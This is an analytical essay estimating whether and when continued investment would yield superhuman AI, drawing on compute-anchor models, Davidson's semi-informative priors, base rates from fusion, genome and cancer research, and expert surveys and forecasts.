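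The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With enough compute, almost any method would work, even simulating all of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast needs background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it turns them into a date. That is a fair defense of the date. But the objection is stronger against the claim that superhuman AI would eventually arrive, because the date doesn't matter there and the result depends mainly on how long computing keeps getting cheaper and where the forecaster sets the threshold.

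Even the evolution anchor may underestimate the compute required. In a prize-winning review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin points out that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that includes one capable of general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, a developer with 10^41 FLOP might use all of it searching designs that don't include a capable one.

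Karnofsky raises a more practical version of this problem. Cotra's method assumes that a developer who can pay for the compute can also set up the training. But training requires a huge number of attempts at the task and some way to tell which ones succeeded. If nobody can arrange this for a task such as running a company, no amount of compute will be enough until someone finds a better method.

The models can also set the threshold too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce transformative AI, researchers would find different methods first. Cotra similarly thought her own forecast was probably too pessimistic about later decades, because it considered only one route to transformative AI. A new method could make her anchors irrelevant, just as aircraft engines made it irrelevant how much muscle a person would need to fly.

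Superhuman AI also needs more than one threshold. It has to match people at virtually all tasks, so the required compute is set by the hardest of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose there are ten broad kinds of work, and for each there is a 95% chance that the most compute anyone can afford would be enough for AI to do it. If the same obstacles affect all ten, the chance that AI could do all of them is 95%, but if the obstacles are unrelated, it is about 60%. The recent models base their compute thresholds on coding and AI research, where AI is already strong and results are fairly easy to check. Even if those estimates are right, the threshold for work that depends on judgment or physical skill could be much higher.

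## Base rates from past research programmes

Forecasters can avoid guessing a compute threshold by looking at how often long research efforts reach their goals. This frequency is a base rate, a starting estimate that leaves out the details of the case at hand. Its support for a claim with no deadline depends on how quickly the yearly chance of success shrinks.

### Why enough time may not be enough

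Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on. The chance of success within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t)

With a constant hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance of success within a century is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If the rate instead starts at 3% and shrinks by a tenth every year, to 2.7%, 2.43% and so on, the chance of success within 30 years is about 25%, and all later years add only one more percentage point.

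Success is certain in the long run if the yearly rates add up to infinity. In the second example they add up to only 30%. The total can be infinite even if the rates keep shrinking, as with 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, but they have to shrink slowly.

Hazard rates can fall because researchers try the most promising ideas first, and also because failure is evidence that the goal is hard. Suppose that half of all goals of some kind have a 3% chance of success each year and the other half are impossible. A new goal of this kind has a 1.5% chance of success in its first year and a 50% chance of eventual success. After 50 years of failure, those figures are about 0.5% and 18%. The goal is as hard as before, but we have learned that it is probably one of the impossible ones.

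### A forecast from failure alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, based a forecast of AGI on this kind of learning. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. This definition is close to superhuman AI but leaves out physical work.

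The traditional formula for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. Applied to AI in 2020, after 64 years of failure, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number that reflects how hard the goal looked at the start. If p is the chance of success in the first year, the chance after n years of failure is

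1 / (n + 1/p)

With p at 1/300, the yearly chance falls to 1/370 after 70 years of failure. To find the chance of success over the next m years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

m / (m + n + 1/p − 1)

The chance for the next century is 100/469, or about 21%. It reaches 50% after 369 years and 90% after more than 3,300. It approaches 100% over longer periods but never reaches it in a finite time.

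The formula assumes that eventual success is certain, because it gives no weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson adds that possibility separately, usually with a starting weight of 10%. Seventy years of failure raise the weight to about 12%, which caps the chance of eventual success at 88% and lowers the chance of success in the next century to about 19%.

### Choosing the first-year chance

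The result depends mostly on p. The table assumes 70 years of failure and that AGI is possible.

| First-year chance (p) | Chance next year | Chance in the next century | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 46% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 37% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 21% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 9% | 1,069 |
| 1/3000 | 0.03% | 3% | 3,069 |

Davidson chose p by comparing AI with four groups of past and present efforts, and he calls all four comparisons fairly weak. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists scientific and technological successes such as the periodic table, antibiotics, powered flight and nuclear power. They took 78 years on average, which suggests a p between 1/100 and 1/50. But the list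 leaves out efforts that failed, and AGI may be harder than anything on it, so Davidson's conservative estimate is 1/300.

The other comparisons limit how high p can reasonably be. Scientists are pursuing many technologies that could transform society, and if each had a p much above 1/100, we would expect an implausible number of breakthroughs. Very few technologies have changed work as much as AGI would, which suggests a p below 1/130. The best data are for notable mathematical conjectures, which AI Impacts found had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Davidson considers that comparison the least relevant, and the rate is probably out of date now that AI can settle long-open conjectures.

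Davidson combined several versions of the method and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. With inputs he considered quite extreme, his estimate for 2100 ranged from 5% to 35%.

### When the trials can run out

Davidson also ran his model with each trial defined as a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Unlike calendar years, these increases depend on budgets. His central inputs imply that the first doubling had about a 1 in 90 chance of producing AGI. He starts the count at the amount of computing that $1 would have bought in 1956. GPT-3 was about 59 doublings above that, and Grok 4 was another 11, so developers have made about 70 doublings without success.

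The limits on chip efficiency and electricity discussed earlier would allow physical compute to grow roughly another 2,000-fold on a flat budget. That is only 11 more doublings, and the table shows the chance that they would be enough to produce superhuman AI.

| Further growth in compute | Doublings | Chance, counting from 1956 | Chance, counting from 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-fold | 11 | 6% | 11% |
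| Million-fold | 20 | 11% | 19% |
| Trillion-fold | 40 | 20% | 32% |

The last column uses another of Davidson's starting points. It excludes every training run below 10^21 FLOP, about as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks, on the grounds that none of them could have produced AGI. It also assumes a 50% chance of success by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation done over the whole of evolution.

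If compute stops growing after 11 doublings, the chance of success stays at 6% or 11% however many centuries the spending lasts. Effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, would double more times, but the number of doublings would still be finite unless algorithms could improve forever.

Research staff fall between these two cases. Davidson defines a trial here as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. With a constant staff, this total keeps growing, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In one projection, the number of researchers grows 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. With p at 1/300, the chance that AGI still doesn't exist after 10,000 years of effort is 51%, compared with 3% when each calendar year is a trial. After 1.2 million years it is still 41%. A constant budget therefore looks much less likely to produce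 AGI if progress depends on multiplying the total effort than if every year counts as a trial.

### What the method leaves out

The method's estimate doesn't depend on how much AI has improved. In 2021, the calendar-year version with p at 1/300 gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Today it gives 2.6%, because the years since then count as failures and fewer years remain before 2036.

Davidson deliberately left this evidence out to find out what a forecaster should believe before looking at it. When researchers can measure what fraction of the way to their goal they have come, he recommends extrapolating from their rate of progress instead, as people did with Moore's law.

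A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the framework, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Years of AGI research also aren't independent trials, since each year's work builds on the last. Davidson tested whether this matters by modeling AGI as a sequence of steps, with the chance of success in the first century held the same. The yearly chances were much lower at first, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of those in the simple model. The objection to the first-trial probability, p, is harder to answer, because choosing p still takes judgment and the result for the next century ranges from 3% to 46% depending on the choice.

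### What long funding has bought elsewhere

Individual research programs can show details that averages leave out, such as whether funding lasted. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, is one of the clearest successes. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and finished two years early, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). It cost the National Institutes of Health about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than the $3 billion planners had expected, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ*.

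The Human Genome Project began with a method that already worked and mainly needed to become faster and cheaper. Its leaders knew roughly how much DNA there was to read. Even so, the 2003 sequence covered only 92% of the genome, because the method couldn't handle some highly repetitive stretches. Another group filled the last gaps in 2022. Efforts to build AI that matches people at "virtually all" tasks could run into a similar problem if the last few tasks need a different method.

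Fusion power, which would generate electricity by merging light atomic nuclei, has received funding for much longer but still supplies no electricity to the grid. The US government began funding fusion research in 1951, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000). In 1976, government planners estimated that about $9 billion a year in today's money would produce fusion energy by 1990, and that about $1 billion a year never would. Actual spending stayed close to the lower figure. A 1980 law set a goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000, but the government never carried out the law, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The administration's budget request for fusion then fell from $483 million for 1985 to $333 million for 1987.

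In 1995, a presidential review panel found that the power produced in fusion experiments had risen 100-millionfold in 20 years. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the panel considered a demonstration reactor by about 2025 a reasonable goal if the money was available. But Congress gave the program 40% less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested, and a new experiment planned at Princeton was among the projects cut.

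Fusion's funding clearly fell short, but that doesn't prove that more money would have worked. The 1976 estimate came from the agency that would have spent the money. ITER, a giant international reactor, has received many billions of dollars, yet its target date for full operation with fusion fuel has slipped from 2018 to 2039.

Rowberg thought the US program couldn't keep making progress toward a power reactor on a flat budget, because it would eventually need larger machines. AI research on a flat budget would face much the same problem if chips stopped improving.

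Cancer research is a better test of sustained spending because its funding never collapsed. The US National Cancer Institute has spent well over $100 billion since the National Cancer Act of 1971. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukemia, and the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991. But after more than 50 years, researchers have not reached the effort's best-known goal of curing cancer as a whole, and it remains a leading cause of death.

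One reason is that cancer is hundreds of diseases, and a cure for one may do nothing for another. Davidson illustrates a similar possibility for AI, in which AGI consists of several unrelated parts and researchers have been attempting each one since 1956. Under Laplace's optimistic rule, a single unfinished part has a 61% chance of being completed by 2120, but the chance of completing all of five such parts is only 8%. That chance is much higher if the same methods improve many parts together.

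### The AI winters

AI research has itself lost funding several times, in periods called AI winters. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised. He emphasized that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, which had far more possibilities to search. Britain then ended most of its support for the field, and the US Defense Department also cut back in the mid-1970s.

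The sums were tiny by today's standards. The Defense Department had been giving MIT, one of the leading centers, about $3 million a year. Funding was cut, but Lighthill's criticism of AI research was largely fair. More money might have produced better ideas sooner, but no budget at the time could have bought the computing power that today's methods use, because that required better chips.

The approach behind Japan's Fifth Generation project failed despite continued funding. From 1982 to 1992, the government spent about $400 million on computers designed to reason with the rules of logic, hoping they would converse, translate and interpret pictures. The engineers built working machines that ran many processors in parallel, but they never acquired those abilities, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones.

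Today's systems can do all three, using neural networks, which many funders had neglected for long periods. A research programme can therefore fail completely while the wider field later reaches its goals. This favors the claim if the spending supports many approaches, and counts against it if all the money goes to whatever works best now.

The AI winters barely affect Davidson's calculation. If 15 of the 70 years had too little funding to count as serious attempts, the chance of success in the next century rises only from 21% to 22%.

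### How much the comparison matters

A forecaster who compares AI with the genome project will expect success within decades, while one who compares it with fusion or cancer research might expect another half century of partial results. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, making gold cheaply from lead and flying to the moon, which is the only one of the four that people have achieved.

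Selection also distorts the comparisons. Successful efforts are easier to remember, which makes p look too high. Funders also tend to abandon efforts that make no progress, so the ones that last are unusually promising. Davidson counts this in AI's favor, since researchers probably wouldn't keep trying for decades if AGI were hopeless. That is reasonable when funders respond to results, but it doesn't support the harder version of the conditional claim, in which spending continues regardless.

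Steady, measurable progress is a better reason to treat AI differently. AI models have improved for years in loss, benchmark scores and the length of tasks they can complete, whereas alchemists worked for centuries without similar progress. AI systems have also reached or passed human level on many of the tasks that superhuman AI would need to do. And AI can do valuable work even if it never becomes superhuman, whereas a fusion reactor generates no useful electricity unless it reaches its goal.

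Fusion research had a measure that improved 100-millionfold and a known target, the conditions under which a reactor produces more energy than it uses. The genome project also had a known target, but AI's measures don't, so nobody can say what fraction of the distance to superhuman AI remains.

One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to start from the base rate and estimate how much more likely the observed progress would be if superhuman AI were coming within a century than if it weren't. If the progress would be ten times as likely, a starting chance of 21% rises to 73%, 9% to 48%, and 37% to 86%. The factor of ten is only an example, and the history of fusion is a reason not to make it much larger, since rapid progress on a good measure can continue for decades without producing a power station.

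## Surveys and expert forecasts

Base rates leave out most of what researchers have learned about AI. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, who know that work well, about when machines will match people. Hardly any of these surveys include a question about whether this will ever happen, so readers have to infer the answer from forecasts with dates.

### The largest survey of researchers

Grace and colleagues sent their 2023 survey to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% responded. Their forecast for tasks, which assumes that science continues undisrupted, is fairly close to P(S | C), but a collapse in AI funding might not count as a disruption of science, and doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a higher standard than superhuman AI has to meet. Both differences suggest that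 the same respondents would give a somewhat earlier date for superhuman AI if they could assume continued spending.

The table compares the combined forecasts with those from two earlier surveys. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
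| 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two 50% dates were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys, so the gap isn't peculiar to one sample. The missing assumption about science may explain part of it, but the order of the questions may explain more. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last. Their date for all occupations can't sensibly be earlier than their date for the last one to be automated. Respondents to the question about tasks weren't first asked to consider hard cases in this way.

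Another difference in wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and their answers put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the same date 34 years away.

Some respondents also estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with less of a single input. Grace and colleagues found that respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen more slowly. Respondents also thought that funding, data, research effort and better algorithms had contributed substantially. This result fits the view that a flat budget would achieve much less once chips stopped improving, though the answers varied widely and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question.

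### How much probability is left for "never"?

Grace and colleagues did not ask separately about the chance that machines would never outperform people at every task. If a respondent entered "never" as a date, the team recorded it as 100 million years. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

A gamma distribution always rises toward 100%. Suppose that a respondent gives a 40% chance within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 68% within 40, because they think there is a 30% chance that the goal is impossible. The fitted curve will pass near those three points and then keep rising toward 100%, although the respondent's own forecast would never go above 70%. The far end of the combined forecast therefore reflects the choice of curve as well as researchers' opinions. The survey shows that researchers left half of the probability for after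 2047, or after 2116 for occupations, but not how they would divide that half between "late" and "never".

In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and included "never" as an option. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. So most of those who didn't expect it within 25 years still expected it eventually. The sample was small, and "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 1,000. *AI timelines* (Roser, 2022) reports that in other surveys about 90% of experts expected human-level AI within 100 years, so at most about 10% could have expected it never to arrive.

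### Doubts about present methods

A later survey of 475 people is often cited as evidence that experts doubt AI will become superhuman. It accompanied a report on the future of AI research from AAAI (2025). Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

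The main report, written by 24 researchers, identifies remaining weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

But the AAAI question covers only current approaches, while the conditional claim also allows for new methods. Someone could give current approaches a 20% chance of success and, if those fail, give researchers an 80% chance of eventually finding one that works. That person would be among the 76% but would put the overall chance of eventual success at 20% + 80% × 80%, or 84%. The meaning of "current approaches" has also become less clear. The panel began work in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and respondents may have disagreed about whether large-scale reinforcement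 learning counted as a new approach.

Several well-known researchers think progress is limited by a lack of new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He still expected a system that could learn as well as a person and then surpass people within about 5 to 20 years. Yann LeCun left Meta around the same time to start a company that builds models of how the physical world works. He has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with programs that reason using explicit symbols.

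Investors are already funding some of the alternatives, and have put billions of dollars into the company Sutskever now runs. This funding doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the missing idea, and none of the three can say how hard it is to find.

### Forecasting panels and prediction markets

The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median estimate was 80% in both groups. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

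This is the closest recent result to an estimate of "ever", but it differs from P(S | C). It excludes physical work, which makes the goal easier to reach than superhuman AI. But the remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100, wars, bans and the possibility that the panel can't agree on what it is seeing. Bans are a serious possibility, since more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A panelist who gave a ban or collapse a 10% chance, and thought AGI impossible in that case, would need to give AGI an 89% chance otherwise to reach 80% overall.

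Asking panelists to predict what the panel will think is a practical way to settle a vague question, but it can confuse readers. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its description of the project, after an error involving this kind of wording.

The expert panel's median date for AGI, which Lee (2026) gives as 2050 in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years.

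Public forecasting platforms mostly collect predicted dates. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, one of the largest, the median date predicted for the first general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Prediction markets are poorly suited to the question of whether superhuman AI will ever arrive, because someone who bet on "never" could never collect. Even a market that closed in 2100 would tie up traders' money for most of a century. The lack of market prices for the claim that continued spending would eventually produce superhuman AI therefore doesn't show that traders doubt it.

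### Disagreements in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his dates more than his view of the outcome. In March 2025 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would stagnate for fifty years or more, mainly because deep learning might be the wrong approach, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025). On the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030.

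Patel starts with mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because progress often comes from persistently combining known ideas and testing the results. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need methods that perform better and can do without new theories. His reply is good for research where tests need little compute, but weaker for pretraining. Extending his conclusion from AI research to every other field needs a separate argument.

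Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would rapidly improve itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about how far this feedback loop would go before it ran out of improvements. Kokotajlo expects faster research to fix current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data, while Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that.

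Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 14 years away. His forecast has also moved closer, since an earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In that interview, one of the guests compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On this view, full automation requires more than smarter AI. The other requirements are a reason to expect delay, but most of them would also improve with time and money.

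Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is at the other end of the range of forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of Christiano's view that puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

All these forecasters think AI will more likely than not be able to replace people at most work within a few decades. Their agreement is strong evidence that people who argue about dates tend to agree that it will happen, but weaker evidence that it is nearly certain. Erdil's median date of 2040, for example, means only that he sees a 50% chance by then. He could place most of the remaining 50% around 2050 or on "never".

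### How good are expert forecasts?

Experts have often been wrong about when AI advances would arrive, predicting them both too early and too late. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a human can do within twenty years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five prominent predictions, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true on time. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be too bold.

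Ordinary researchers have recently made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did both in about three years. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named one in computer and mathematical work, a category that includes their own jobs.

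In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 fit this pattern. Its experts expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

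These errors matter less to a claim with no deadline, and they slightly support it. If researchers place a task decades away and AI does it in three years, their belief that other tasks are very far off deserves less trust. But the largest surprises were in mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment or physical skill. No one has a track record of correctly predicting that something will never happen, because such a prediction can be proved wrong but not confirmed.

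Selection also affects the answers. People who think AI is hopeless seldom make a career of it, and company leaders benefit when investors expect success. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI sample, may have the opposite bias, since few of them can afford to work at the largest scale. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Perhaps more important, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Many of the forecasts were probably quick guesses, which would help explain why small changes in wording moved them by decades.

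Experts also base their opinions on much of the same evidence, including scaling laws, benchmark scores and the recent results in mathematics. When several change their minds in the same month, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, they may all be reacting to the same few events. The panel's 80% is therefore a useful check for anyone whose estimate is near 10% or 99%, but someone who has already weighed that evidence should move only part of the way toward 80%.
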